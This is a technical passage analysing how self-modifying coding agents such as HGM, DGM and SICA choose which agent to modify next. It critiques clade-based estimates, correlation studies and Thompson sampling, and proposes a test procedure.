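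The argument holds for such a policy, but not for a system that maximizes the action values of a different policy. In the toy case, for example, the system uses the action values of the policy that rejects every child. The theorem refers to "the CMP oracle" without specifying π. Since the proof defines the Gödel machine as an optimal policy for the process, the conclusion follows only if the oracle returns the values of an optimal policy. The theorem is then correct but modest, because anyone who knows the exact value of every option under optimal play can play optimally, in chess as well as in self-modification.

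HGM has to estimate CMP from test results rather than consult a perfect oracle, which is why Wang and colleagues describe it as approximating the Gödel machine. They give no bound on the loss that errors in the estimate can cause. Under the usual worst-case bound, if every estimate is within ε of the optimal action value, a single choice can lose up to 2ε, because the system may overrate the worse option by ε and underrate the better one by ε. Over b modifications, the losses can add up to 2εb. With an error of one percentage point and 80 modifications, that is 160 points on a 100-point scale, so the bound guarantees nothing. Actual losses may be far smaller, but only experiments can show whether they are.

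The main reason to look at lineages is therefore still the objective, which scores only the final agent. The theorem doesn't show that HGM picks the right lineages.

### Three meanings of "improvement potential"

Papers on self-modifying agents use phrases like "improvement potential" to mean at least three things, and an agent can rank high on one and low on another.

CMP measures **the best score a clade reaches**. This is a level rather than a gain, so an agent's own score counts towards it. In the toy case, an agent that scored 0.62 and could not produce a working child would have a CMP of 0.62 with four modifications left, higher than B's 0.60, even though it could not improve. CMP measures how good the end product will be, whatever the reason. Wang and colleagues introduce metaproductivity as a measure of agents' ability to improve their self-improvement skills, but the formula for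 CMP has no term for that ability.

**The average gain of children over their parent.** In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the HGM team) define the improvement of a parent P as

Δ(P) = (average test score of P's three children) − (test score of P)

The best parent in a pool is the one with the largest Δ, even if that Δ is negative. In one of the two banking pools, the best parent's children scored an average of 2.0 points lower than it did, and the other parents' children fell even further below their own parents. The largest Δ was 19.6 points in the other banking pool, and 4.0 and 1.5 points in the two coding pools.

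Subtracting the parent's score removes the advantage that CMP gives strong agents, but it creates a bias against them. If luck raises the parent's measured score by two points, its measured gain falls by two points. A high scorer also has less room to improve. The measure therefore has some built-in tendency to show small gains for top scorers.

*Hyperagents* extends the idea to later generations. To choose which agents to carry over to a new type of task, Zhang and colleagues compute a growth score:

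G(i) = (1/|D|) × sum over j in D of (α_j − α_i) × 0.6^d(i, j)

D is the set of agent i's descendants, α is an agent's score, and d(i, j) is the number of generations between i and j. A gain two generations away is discounted to 36 percent of its size because agent i contributed less to it. The formula requires at least three descendants to limit noise. If B has four generations of descendants in a single line, its growth score is 3.1 points, while A's cannot be above zero. So B wins whatever budget remains. But averaging can lower the growth score of a long line even as its agents improve. A fifth generation, at 0.65, would be the best agent so far, yet it would lower B's growth score to 2.9 points because its discounted gain is below the average of the others.

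A simpler variant counts successes and ignores their size. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), which concerns agents that evolve programs, defines the "descendant potential" of a parent or lineage as

g = (α + s)/(α + β + n) − α/(α + β)

where n is the number of descendants with settled results, s is the number that improved on their own parent, and α and β are constants that pull the rate towards a neutral starting value. With α = β = 1, four improvements out of four give +0.33 and none out of four gives −0.33. An agent without descendants gets zero. Ten improvements of a tenth of a point look the same as ten improvements of five points, which may be why the system gives g only a small weight and uses it to separate candidates that are otherwise comparable.

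**Skill at making modifications.** A child may be good because its parent edits well or because the parent's code was easy to improve. CMP and the average gain cannot tell these apart, since in a tree each agent edits its own code. Separating them takes an experiment in which one agent edits another. *Hyperagents* makes this possible because its agents have two parts, a task agent that solves the problems and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. Zhang and colleagues hold the meta agent M fixed, let it produce up to k new task agents starting from task agent A, and measure

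imp@k = (score of the best new task agent) − (score of A)

They took agents from runs on paper review and robot reward design and gave them a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The starting task agents, old and transferred, scored close to zero on it. After 50 modifications, the median results over five runs were:

| What the experiment transferred | Median imp@50 |
|---|---|
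| Neither part | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.630 |

Agents with nearly the same task score thus differed greatly in how much they could improve it, and almost all of the difference came from the part that makes modifications. This is the clearest evidence that skill at modifying agents is separate from skill at the task, but the setting made a gap between the two more likely. The original task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so a competent editor could easily make a first gain. Grading mathematics also has little in common with rewriting code, whereas in DGM, SICA and HGM the benchmark and the self-modification are both coding work, so the gap is probably smaller there.

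The experiment doesn't validate the growth score either, because Zhang and colleagues used it to pick the agents for transfer but did not compare these agents with ones picked for high benchmark scores.

The choice of parent depends on how much modifying an agent again would raise the expected quality of the final agent, compared with modifying a different one. This is a difference between two GMP values, and none of the three quantities matches it exactly. The best score in a clade is closest to this difference near the end of a process that cannot go back, and modifying skill matters most when many modifications remain.

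### An earlier rule that judged changes in hindsight

The idea of judging a self-modification by its later effects is older than language models. The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber and colleagues developed in the 1990s, applies it to a program that learns over a single lifetime and can change its own way of learning. The program saves its earlier settings, checks from time to time whether its past changes have helped, and undoes those that have not.

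Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, gives the test. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be the times at which the surviving changes began. The changes pass if

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < (R(t) − R(v₂))/(t − v₂) < …

The first term is the average reward per unit of time over the whole lifetime, and each later term is the average since one of the changes. For every surviving change, the average since that change must be higher than the average since the change before it.

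For example, suppose a program makes one change at time 10, when its total reward is 10, and another at time 20, when the total is 30. At time 30 the total is 45. The average reward per unit of time is 1.5 over the whole lifetime, 1.75 since the first change and 1.5 since the second. The first change passes the test, but the second fails, so the program undoes it.

Because each period runs up to the present, a change gets credit for later changes that it made possible, and it also suffers from later failures until the program removes them. Schmidhuber calls this dependence recursive because a change's success depends partly on the success of the later changes it enables. The same reasoning supports judging an agent by its clade instead of its own score. If the program checks too early, it will undo a change whose benefits are slow to arrive, so it also has to learn when to run the test.

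The algorithm needs only a record of rewards, with no oracle or proof. Schmidhuber's later paper, *Gödel Machines*, contrasts this success-story algorithm with the proof-based design, noting that it measures how useful past changes have been and does not necessarily favor the provably best ones. It also works along a single chain, so going back means removing the newer changes. A tree keeps both the older and newer versions, so the search can leave a disappointing clade, losing only the budget already used on it, and return if the alternatives turn out worse.

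## Testing whether a benchmark score predicts an agent's descendants

Anyone with a finished tree can check how well benchmark scores predict descendants by seeing whether, among the agents that have descendants, the higher scorers also had better ones. Wang and colleagues, the HGM team, ran this check on trees grown by SICA, DGM and HGM. They found fairly weak correlations for the benchmark score and stronger ones for their own clade-based estimate. The weak correlations are their main evidence for what they call the metaproductivity-performance mismatch.

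### HGM's correlation study

The study's target for each agent is the highest pass rate that any of its descendants achieved, which Wang and colleagues call the empirical CMP. Unlike CMP, it excludes the agent's own score, because otherwise, if an agent outscored all its descendants, that agent's score would be used to predict itself.

For SICA and DGM, the predictor is the agent's own pass rate, so the study doesn't test DGM's discount for children or SICA's credit for speed and low cost. For HGM, the predictor is the clade's pass rate, which is the total passes of the agent and its descendants divided by their total tests. These totals include the best descendant's tests, so the predictor would partly contain the result it is meant to predict. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues leave out the agent's own tests and the entire branch, starting from one of the agent's children, that contains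 the best descendant.

For example, suppose agent P solved 8 of 20 tasks and has two children, X and Y. X solved 12 of 20, and X's only child solved 13. Y solved 9, and Y's only child solved 10. P's target is 65 percent, the pass rate of X's child. HGM's prediction for P leaves out P and X's branch, so it uses only Y and its child, which together passed 19 of 40 tests, or 47.5 percent. This is far below the target, but the gap doesn't matter because a correlation measures only whether high predictions go with high targets.

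The results are Pearson correlations, which range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. In the weighted version, each agent counts in proportion to the number of tests used to make its prediction.

| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks), weighted | Same, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Same, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA (own score) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM (own score) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
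| HGM (clade pass rate) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

A selection rule has to choose between agents, so it matters how often the one with the higher prediction also has the higher target. For two agents picked at random, the probability is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation, if the values are roughly normally distributed. That gives 59 percent for DGM's 0.285, 65 percent for SICA's 0.444 and 78 percent for HGM's 0.778, so even by these figures the benchmark score does better than the 50 percent expected by chance.

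The chart on the paper's first page shows only the weighted correlations. On SWE-bench, HGM's lead over SICA is much smaller without weighting, at 0.512 against 0.444, or 67 percent of pairs against 65. On Polyglot, HGM's lead is larger without weighting. SICA's weighted and unweighted correlations are identical on each benchmark because it tests every agent on the full set of tasks.

### Problems with the comparison

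The SICA and DGM rows use the same predictor, the agent's own pass rate, but SICA's correlation is higher on SWE-bench and lower on Polyglot. This is probably because each row comes from that system's own tree. If so, the gap between 0.285 and 0.778 reflects different trees as well as different predictors. Correlations also depend on how widely the scores in a tree vary. A tree whose agents all score between 50 and 55 percent will usually show a lower correlation than one whose agents range from 20 to 55 percent, even if scores and descendants are related in the same way in both. Computing both predictors on HGM's tree, which also records every agent's own results, would have avoided these problems.

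The paper doesn't report margins of error or how many agents each correlation is based on, but its other figures allow some estimates if the correlations come from the same runs as the main comparison. On SWE-bench, SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 tests. At 60 tests per agent, that is about six agents, and at most five of them can have descendants. With five data points, SICA's correlation of 0.444 has a 95 percent interval from −0.72 to 0.95. HGM's settings let its tree grow to about 55 agents in 800 tests. Its predictor needs agents with at least two children, because leaving out an only child's branch leaves no descendants to measure, and at most 27 of the 55 agents can have two children. With 27 agents, the interval around HGM's correlation of 0.512 runs from 0.16 to 0.75, which easily includes SICA's and DGM's correlations. The true uncertainty is greater, because these intervals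 assume independent data points and the clades in a tree overlap.

**Noisy scores.** Random error in a predictor lowers its correlation with anything. If R is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences between agents, then

measured correlation = true correlation × √R

and noise in the target lowers it further. Suppose the agents' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 6 points. With 60 tests per agent, the noise is also about 6 points, so R is 0.5, and even a perfect relation would appear as a correlation of 0.71. With 10 tests, the noise is 16 points and a perfect relation would appear as 0.35. DGM tests many of its agents on only 10 tasks, so noise alone could account for much of its low correlation.

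The two explanations call for different remedies. A search should look at an agent's descendants if the agent's true ability predicts them poorly, but if true ability predicts them well and the system has measured it badly, more tests of each agent would also help. HGM's estimate pools the tests of many related agents, so it would do better in either case. Wang and colleagues mention the larger sample as an advantage of the clade. Testing every agent a second time would show how much of the score's weakness as a predictor comes from noise. DGM's public logs can't show this because DGM scored each agent only once.

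**Unequal numbers of descendants.** The target is the best descendant's score, which tends to rise with the number of descendants. If descendants' measured scores vary around a common average with a standard deviation of 8 points, the best of five will be about 9 points above the average, and the best of twenty about 15 points above it. DGM and SICA give more children to high scorers, and HGM gives more to clades with high pass rates. Each rule therefore tends to raise the target for the agents it favors, which makes its predictor look more accurate.

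Another effect works in the opposite direction, lowering the correlations for the agent's own score, most of all in trees with long successful lines. An agent's target can never be lower than the target of any of its descendants, because their descendants are also its descendants. Scores, however, tend to rise down a successful line. If four agents in a line score 40, 45, 55 and 50 percent, the first three have targets of 55, 55 and 50. The correlation between score and target is then −0.94, although nothing is wrong with the search and the scores improved for most of it. The starting agent is the extreme case, because it usually has one of the lowest scores in the tree and its target is at least as high as any other agent's.

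**The leave-out step.** Removing the best descendant's branch from HGM's prediction does not fully prevent leakage, because the study decides which branch to remove after looking at the results. Imagine that agents pass on nothing at all and every child's score is a random draw from the same normal distribution. If an agent has two childless children with equally many tests, its target is the higher of the two scores and its prediction is the lower. These two numbers are related, because when the higher score is low, the lower one has to be low as well. Their correlation is

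1/(π − 1) ≈ 0.47

The correlation is 0.44 with five children per agent and 0.39 with ten. In the same imaginary world, an agent's own score has zero correlation with the target. HGM's predictor therefore has a built-in advantage of roughly 0.4 that is unrelated to inheritance. Real trees have deeper branches and unequal numbers of tests, so the exact advantage will differ, but the unweighted 0.512 on SWE-bench is hardly above it. The other three HGM correlations are clearly higher, which suggests that sibling branches carry some information about each other. Leaving out a randomly chosen branch would have removed the built-in advantage.

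A search has to pick a parent before it knows how the parent's clade will turn out, but the study computes HGM's predictions from the finished tree. That tree includes branches that grew long after the system first had to decide whether to expand an agent. An agent's own score is usually available soon after its creation, whereas an agent without children has no clade record beyond its own tests. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of how well the clade estimate works early on, when HGM too must rely on the agent's own results.

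**Descendants with few tests.** The formula for the target sets no minimum number of tests per descendant. HGM runs 800 tests over 55 agents, an average of fewer than 15 each, and spreads them unevenly. If an agent has ten descendants, each with a true pass rate of 50 percent and five tests, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one passes all five. HGM keeps testing agents that pass, which corrects many lucky streaks. But Wang and colleagues report that many agents solved their first ten tasks and then did worse, because easy tasks finish first.

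The paper's appendix also appears to contain a misprint. It identifies the branch to leave out by finding the agent with the highest ratio of passes to failures in the whole clade, and the clade includes the agent under study. If that agent has the best record itself, no child's branch contains the winner, so the formula has no answer. Most likely the formula should exclude the agent, as the one for the target does. If the code follows the printed version, it must treat agents that outscore all their descendants in some special way, and those are the clearest cases of the mismatch. (A smaller slip: in the text of an earlier version, Wang and colleagues give the unweighted Polyglot figure as 0.8783, while the tables in both versions have 0.873.)

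The study is reasonable evidence that relatives' results help predict an agent's best descendant. It is much weaker evidence that an agent's true ability is a poor predictor, because noise and the position of early agents both lower the correlation for the score.

### An experiment with equal numbers of children

The parent-choice experiment in *Beneath the Surface* gives every parent three children, which avoids the problem of unequal numbers of descendants. It uses two benchmarks. One has 97 requests from bank customers, which an agent must handle with the bank's documents and tools. The other, Terminal-Bench 2, has 89 command-line tasks. The experiment runs each benchmark with two scaffolds. MiniSWE allows changes to its source code, while Codex allows changes only to the prompts, settings and programs around its core. Each of the four combinations of benchmark and scaffold has its own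 pool of four parents.

The parents in each pool are the final agents from runs of four existing methods for evolving agents. All 16 parents then went through the same steps:

1. The parent attempts 50 training tasks once.
2. One fixed procedure analyses the attempts and modifies the parent, three separate times, which gives three children.
3. The parent and its children each attempt 27 banking or 20 terminal tasks that played no role in the earlier steps, eight times over.

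The team then asked how often three existing selection rules would have picked the parent with the largest gain, meaning its children's average score minus its own. The rule from *Hyperagents* samples by score and number of children, A-Evolve's rule picks the highest scorer, and GEPA's rule samples among agents that have the best score on at least one task. The team left out the fourth method, AHE, because it always picks the newest agent, and "newest" has no meaning in a pool without a common history.

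| Pool | Largest average gain, in points | Rules picked that parent, percent | Random pick, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | −2.0 | 17.5 | 25 |
| Banking, Codex | +19.6 | 8.8 | 25 |
| Terminal, MiniSWE | +4.0 | 59.5 | 25 |
| Terminal, Codex | +1.5 | 55.7 | 25 |

The parent with the highest test score did not have the largest gain in any pool, but this could easily happen by chance.

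The averages in the third column combine rules that behave differently. A-Evolve's greedy rule normally contributes either 0 or 100 percent, while the *Hyperagents* rule spreads its choices fairly evenly when scores are close. The three rules could hardly have averaged nearly 60 percent in the terminal pools unless the greedy rule picked the best parent in both, and the low banking figures mean that it failed to do so in the banking pools. The greedy rule was therefore probably right in two of the four pools, and a random pick would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

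The greedy rule could succeed where the top scorer never did because the two were based on different scores, and a different agent led on each. The top scorer is the agent that did best over the eight passes on the test tasks. The greedy rule used scores from a single pass over 19 or 20 validation tasks, with a standard error of about 10 points, so luck may explain much of its success on terminal tasks.

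Judging parents by gain, their children's average score minus their own, also puts high scorers at a disadvantage. If children here inherited about 65 percent of the difference between parents, as in DGM's logs, a parent at 50 percent in a pool averaging 45 would have children at about 48, and a parent at 40 would have children at about 42. The lower-scoring parent would have the larger gain, +1.75 against −1.75, even though its children scored 6.5 points lower. Whenever children inherit less than the full difference, the top scorer has the smallest expected gain, but a search that needs one excellent agent might still be right to expand it.

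Noise adds to this handicap because a lucky score raises a parent's rank and lowers its measured gain. Ranking the parents by four of the eight passes and computing gains from the other four would have prevented most of this noise effect.

The measured gains are uncertain. On the full benchmarks, agents' scores typically varied by about 3 points from pass to pass. For eight passes over 20 or 27 tasks, that variation implies an error of about 2 points in each agent's score and 2.4 points in each measured gain, not counting differences between the three edits of the same parent. If no parent in a pool truly gained, the largest of four measured gains would average about 2.5 points. The best gains in the terminal pools, 4.0 and 1.5 points, could therefore occur without any real difference between the parents. The best gain in one banking pool, 19.6 points, is too large to explain this way, and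 the existing rules did worst in that pool.

The experiment also measures the average improvement over one generation, whereas HGM's correlation study uses the best score in any generation. It therefore misses an edit that helps only after further changes. The experiment doesn't include a clade-based rule either, so it cannot show whether HGM's clade-based rule would have chosen better parents.

Because the same procedure modified every agent, the experiment also doesn't test whether better coders make better edits. It measures how easily a given scaffold can be improved from outside. He's analysis allows a rough comparison for DGM, where agents edit themselves. Edits in the full system raised the score by an average of 1.1 points over 39 children, while edits in the control run, all made by the original agent, lowered it by an average of 0.7 points over 24 children. The difference of 1.8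 points has a standard error of about 1.8, so it could easily be chance.

Despite its findings, *Beneath the Surface* builds a revised version of A-Evolve that still expands the agent with the highest validation score. It breaks exact ties by choosing the agent that does worse than the starting agent on the fewest tasks. This version beat the original on both benchmarks with both scaffolds, but it changed four parts of the system at once, so the result does not show whether the tie-break helped.

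### Three parents at a time

*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retrospectively analyzes a tree of training algorithms. The system that produced it, POISE, starts from GRPO, a standard method for improving language models by reinforcement learning, and uses a language model to propose and implement variants. It scores each variant by training a small model with it and testing that model on six sets of mathematics problems. The variants do not rewrite themselves, so skill at modification is not a factor. But as with self-modifying agents, POISE selects which variants to develop further, choosing three parents in each round.

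In 21 rounds, Xia and colleagues could compare the later descendants of the three parents. In 11 of those rounds, the highest-scoring parent did not have the best descendant. In one of these 11, the parents scored 47.3, 45.2 and 44.2. The lowest-scoring parent led to the best algorithm of the whole run, at 52.5, while the descendants of the highest-scoring parent never scored above 48.4.

The top scorer among three parents had the best descendant in 10 of the 21 rounds, whereas a random pick would average seven. This is weak evidence that the score carries information, because a random pick would be right at least ten times in about one case in eight. Comparing pairs of parents from the same round is less favorable to the score, since the lower scorer had the better descendant in 26 of 50 pairs, which is no better than a coin toss.

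Noise is again part of the difficulty. Two of the six test sets, from the AIME competition, have only 30 problems each, and one problem on either set changes the overall score by 0.67 points. In the round just described, the highest- and lowest-scoring parents differ by 3.1 points, and 2 of those points come from three problems on one of these sets.

The rounds are also a selective sample, because POISE picks its three parents using score, diversity, and a statistical estimate of how much better a variant's descendants are likely to be. A low-scoring variant therefore gets into a round only when it does well on another criterion, which makes the score look less useful than it would in a random sample. The parents also had unequal numbers of descendants, a weakness the count shares with HGM's study.

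Of 33 selections in which the parent scored below the original GRPO, 27 eventually led to a descendant that beat the original. This supports keeping low-scoring variants in the archive, as do the score dips among the ancestors of DGM's best agent. It does not show how much of the search budget they should get, because the analysis covers only variants that POISE had already selected for expansion.

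### Running the test on one's own archive

How well an agent's score predicts its descendants' performance probably varies with the benchmark, the model and how agents modify themselves, so a team that plans many searches may want to measure it directly. The following procedure avoids most of the problems above.

1. **Freeze the archive and record the predictions.** For every agent, write down what each candidate rule would use, such as the agent's own score, its clade's pass rate or its weight under DGM's formula. Use only results that exist at that moment, as a real search would have to.
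2. **Choose parents from the whole range of scores.** Divide the archive into low, middle and high scorers and draw at random from each group. Parents that an earlier rule favored would give a biased sample.
3. **Give every parent the same number of children by the same process.** Keep the models, instructions and time limits the same, and choose the failed tasks that the parents learn from in the same way. If agents normally edit themselves, let them do so here, since their editing skill is part of what the test should capture. Having one fixed agent edit a second copy of each parent would show how much that skill contributes. Report the share of children that don't run, because a parent with many broken children is a poor choice however good the rest are.
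4. **Test everyone on fresh tasks.** Parents and children should face the same tasks, equally often, and none that the search has used. Otherwise a parent that has adapted to the search's tasks will pass this adaptation on, and its children will look better than they are.
5. **Report both the best child's score and the average gain.** To avoid rewarding luck, pick the best child on half of the tests and take its score from the other half. For the gain, subtract the parent's score on the fresh tasks, not the archive score that served as the prediction.
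6. **Compare all predictors on the same parents and give margins of error.** To estimate a margin, resample whole families, each consisting of a parent and its children, since children of the same parent are not independent.

Steps 3 and 5 are the most useful for distinguishing the competing explanations. If the archive score predicts the best child's score but is unrelated to the gain, high scorers are good parents because their children inherit their high performance, and selecting parents by score is reasonable. A clade's pass rate is worth its extra complexity only if it predicts better than the agent's own score when both use the same number of tests.

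The number of parents limits what such a test can show. With 20 parents, a measured correlation of 0.4 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.72. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, a team needs about 47 parents. With two children each, that means 94 modifications and 141 agents. At 40 tests per agent, the team would need 5,640 test runs, seven times the budget of a single run in HGM's main comparison. Wang and colleagues say their experiments with all three systems cost about $5,000, so this test would probably cost several thousand dollars with similarly cheap models. For a fixed total number of children, using more parents with fewer children each usually gives a better estimate of the correlation.

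One generation may also be too short a test if the search will have many modifications left. In that case, each parent should get an equal budget of, say, four modifications for its whole clade, with the same rule used in every clade to choose which descendant to modify next. The best descendant's score then replaces the best child's. This takes twice as many modifications as giving each parent two children, but it can detect an agent whose descendants improve only after the first generation.

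A team that can't generate new children can still get a rough answer from an existing tree. For each agent with at least two children, the team can pick one child's branch at random and use the best score in it as the target. It then predicts that target from the agent's own score and from the clade's pass rate, using only tests that finished before that child existed. Choosing the branch at random removes the built-in advantage of HGM's leave-out step. The branches will still differ in size, so the team should at least repeat the comparison with only the first child in each branch as the target.

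## Estimating a clade's promise and sampling from it

HGM replaces an agent's own score with the pooled test results of its clade, then picks the next parent at random, favoring clades with good results. It uses the pooled results to estimate clade metaproductivity (CMP), the expected score of the best agent in a clade when the search ends, because CMP can't be measured during the search.

### The clade estimate

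Wang and colleagues use the clade's pass rate. Their correlation study left out part of each clade to avoid leakage, but the search itself counts everything:

estimate(a) = (passes of a and all its descendants) / (tests of a and all its descendants)

If an agent solved 9 of 20 tasks and its two children solved 13 and 14 of 20, the estimate for its clade is 36/60, or 60 percent. Every test counts the same, so an agent with 40 tests has twice the weight of one with 20. Updating the totals takes little computation, because HGM adds each new result to the counts of the tested agent and all its ancestors.

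Pooling the results of three agents increases the sample from 20 tests to 60. At a pass rate near 50 percent, this reduces the standard error from 11 percentage points to 6.5. However, the smaller error applies to the three agents' average pass rate and doesn't make the estimate of the parent's own pass rate more precise.

Some benchmarks give a graded score instead of a pass or a fail. In *Beyond the Node*, Lai, Lai and Liu (2026) apply the clade idea to the design of heuristics, short programs that find good solutions to problems such as routing and packing. They scale each score to between 0 and 1 and count a score of 0.7 as 0.7 of a pass and 0.3 of a failure. The textbook alternative, recording a full pass with a probability of 0.7, would have added too much noise with so few tests.

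### Beliefs about a pass rate

A pass rate of 60 percent means little if it comes from five tests. HGM therefore treats each clade's pass rate as an unknown number θ and keeps a belief about it, which is a curve showing how plausible each value of θ is. The curve is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), and its height at θ is proportional to

θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1)

Before any tests, a = b = 1 and the curve is flat, so every pass rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible. If the true rate is θ, a pass has probability θ, so by Bayes' rule observing a pass multiplies the curve's height at θ by θ, which raises a by one. A failure multiplies the height by 1 − θ, which raises b by one. After s passes and f failures, the belief is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f).

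Its mean and standard deviation are

mean = a/(a + b)

standard deviation = √(mean × (1 − mean)/(a + b + 1))

For 9 passes in 20 tests, the belief is Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 45 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points. For 36 passes in 60 tests, it is Beta(37, 25), with a mean of just under 60 percent and a standard deviation of 6 points. The mean is always slightly closer to 50 percent than the measured rate, because the flat starting curve counts as one extra pass and one extra failure.

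### Thompson sampling

A search that always took the clade with the highest mean would have the same weakness as greedy choice, since an agent that was unlucky in its first few tests might never get another chance. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, avoids this. It draws one random value from each belief and takes the option with the highest draw, so the probability of picking an option equals the probability that it is the best, given the beliefs.

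Suppose one agent has passed 12 of 20 tests and another has passed 3 of 10. The second agent's draw will be higher about 7 percent of the time. If the second agent had instead passed 30 of 100, its measured rate would be the same, but the range of plausible values for its true rate would be much narrower, and its draw would be higher less than 1 percent of the time. An agent with few tests therefore keeps some chance of being chosen, and that chance shrinks as bad results accumulate. DGM's formula lacks this feature because it ignores the number of tests.

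### The expansion step

Once HGM has decided to make a new agent, it goes through these steps:

1. For each agent in the tree, take the clade's passes and failures and add one to each.
2. Multiply both numbers by τ, a factor that grows during the search.
3. Draw one value from the Beta distribution with these two numbers.
4. Choose the agent with the highest draw.
5. Have that agent modify itself, and add the child to the tree with no passes and no failures.

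The factor τ is the schedule that sharpens the choices:

τ = B/b

where B is the total budget and b is what remains of it. Multiplying both numbers by τ leaves the mean of the belief unchanged and divides its standard deviation by roughly √τ. The draws then stay closer to the means, and the clade with the highest mean wins more often. If the budget is 800 test runs, as in the main comparison, τ is 1 at the start, 2 after 400 runs, 4 after 600 and 10 after 720. Most of the sharpening therefore happens near the end.

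The usual argument for such a schedule is that exploration is useful only if there is time to use what it finds. That argument is weaker here, because a search that can fall back on its best existing agent may do best to use its last modifications on a risky parent with a low average. The schedule makes the search less likely to choose such a parent.

Some evidence for the schedule comes from a neighboring field. Lai and colleagues use the same ratio of total to remaining budget, and removing it made their heuristics 6.7 percent worse on routing problems with 50 cities and 0.4 percent worse on a packing problem. Both figures are averages of three runs, and the heuristics do not modify themselves.

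### A worked tree

Consider a tree of seven agents, each tested on 20 tasks. The root solved 8. Its child A solved 12, and A's two children solved 5 and 6. The root's other child, B, solved 9, and B's two children solved 13 and 14.

A outscores B by 15 points, but A's clade stands at 23/60 (38 percent) and B's at 36/60 (60 percent). In a direct comparison at the start of the schedule, B's draw is higher than A's about 99 percent of the time. HGM is designed to favor B here, since A's children have done poorly and B's have done well.

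The search chooses among all seven agents, not just A and B, and the child that solved 14 of 20 has a higher mean than B. B's draw beats that child's only about 23 percent of the time. The next table gives each agent's chance of becoming the next parent, in percent. For comparison, it also gives the chances under Thompson sampling from each agent's own results and under DGM's formula.

| Agent | Own result | Clade result | HGM | Thompson sampling, own result | DGM |
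|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 8/20 | 67/140 | under 1 | under 1 | 4 |
| A | 12/20 | 23/60 | under 1 | 16 | 10 |
| A's first child | 5/20 | 5/20 | under 1 | under 1 | 3 |
| A's second child | 6/20 | 6/20 | under 1 | under 1 | 5 |
| B | 9/20 | 36/60 | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| B's first child | 13/20 | 13/20 | 32 | 30 | 35 |
| B's second child | 14/20 | 14/20 | 56 | 52 | 37 |

Pooling the clade cuts A's share of the draws from 16 percent to nearly zero and gives most of that share to B. The two strong children get 88 percent of the draws with pooling and 82 percent without it, so in this tree the two versions of Thompson sampling would usually make the same kind of choice.

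The following table shows how the schedule changes the competition with B's stronger child if the test results stay the same.

| Budget left | τ | B's draw beats the 14/20 child's | The 13/20 child's draw beats the 14/20 child's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 23% | 37% |
| 50% | 2 | 15% | 32% |
| 25% | 4 | 7% | 26% |
| 10% | 10 | 1% | 16% |

(The first row is slightly artificial, because this tree has already used 140 tests. With a budget of 800, τ would be 1.21 by then and B would win 21 percent of the time.)

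Late in the search, HGM almost never goes back to B for a third child, even though B has produced the two best agents in the tree.

### Why a modest ancestor rarely comes first

Wang and colleagues argue that a clade estimate recognizes a modest ancestor whose descendants keep advancing. The estimate does raise such an agent above its own score, as it does for B. But it can never put that agent at the top of the ranking, because a parent's estimate is a weighted average of its own score and its children's estimates. For B,

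0.60 = (1/3) × 0.45 + (1/3) × 0.65 + (1/3) × 0.70

If a parent scores below its clade's average, at least one of its children must have an estimate above that average. A modest parent with good descendants therefore ranks below at least one of them, apart from small shifts caused by the extra pass and failure. It is selected for expansion only when its random draw comes out high, and the schedule makes that rarer as the budget runs out.

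The clade estimate is thus better at steering the search away from an agent with poor descendants, like A, than at returning it to a proven parent like B. This does no harm if B's children inherited whatever made B a good parent, because HGM then expands the best of them, which is the right choice. But if B's scaffold is unusually easy to improve and its children have already used up the easy improvements, a third child of B might be a better choice.

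### Agents without children

An agent without descendants is the only member of its clade, so its estimate is its own pass rate. For such agents, HGM relies on the same benchmark score that its designers criticize, though it handles small samples better than a greedy rule. The clade adds information only once an agent has children with test results.

Every new agent starts in this position, and many never leave it. In the worked tree, four of the seven agents have no children, and they receive 88 percent of the draws. If benchmark scores are a weak guide to future descendants, this is a serious gap, because a search constantly has to choose among new agents.

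HGM also doesn't use a parent's results to set its belief about a child, though it counts the child's results toward the parent. It therefore treats two new agents that have each passed one of two tests the same, even if one's parent passes 60 percent of its tests and the other's passes 25 percent. The parent's score would help, since children in DGM's logs partly inherited it. An obvious improvement would be to start the belief about each child near its parent's pass rate instead of at 50 percent, and to give that starting value as much weight as a few test results.

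### A future maximum and a present average

CMP depends on the clade's best agent at the end of the search, whereas the estimate averages over every agent in the clade today, including failed ones.

Averages hide progress. Take a line of four agents that score 40, 45, 50 and 55 percent on equally many tests, and another line in which all four score 50. The first line is improving and already has the better agent, but its founder has an estimate of 47.5 percent and the founder of the stagnant line has 50. (HGM can still continue the first line from its newest agent, which competes with its own 55 percent.)

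Summed counts also hide how much results vary within a branch. Lai and colleagues criticize a standard tree-search rule for treating a branch with results of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 the same as one with 0.0, 1.0 and 0.2, although the second has produced an excellent result. HGM's counts have the same problem, and so do Lai and colleagues' own Beta counts, in which both branches add up to 1.2 passes and 1.8 failures.

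Wang and colleagues reply to part of this. HGM chooses which agent to test with a second round of Thompson sampling, using each agent's own results instead of its clade's. Strong agents therefore get more tests, and because each test counts equally, they get more weight in the clade average. Wang and colleagues call the result a "soft maximum".

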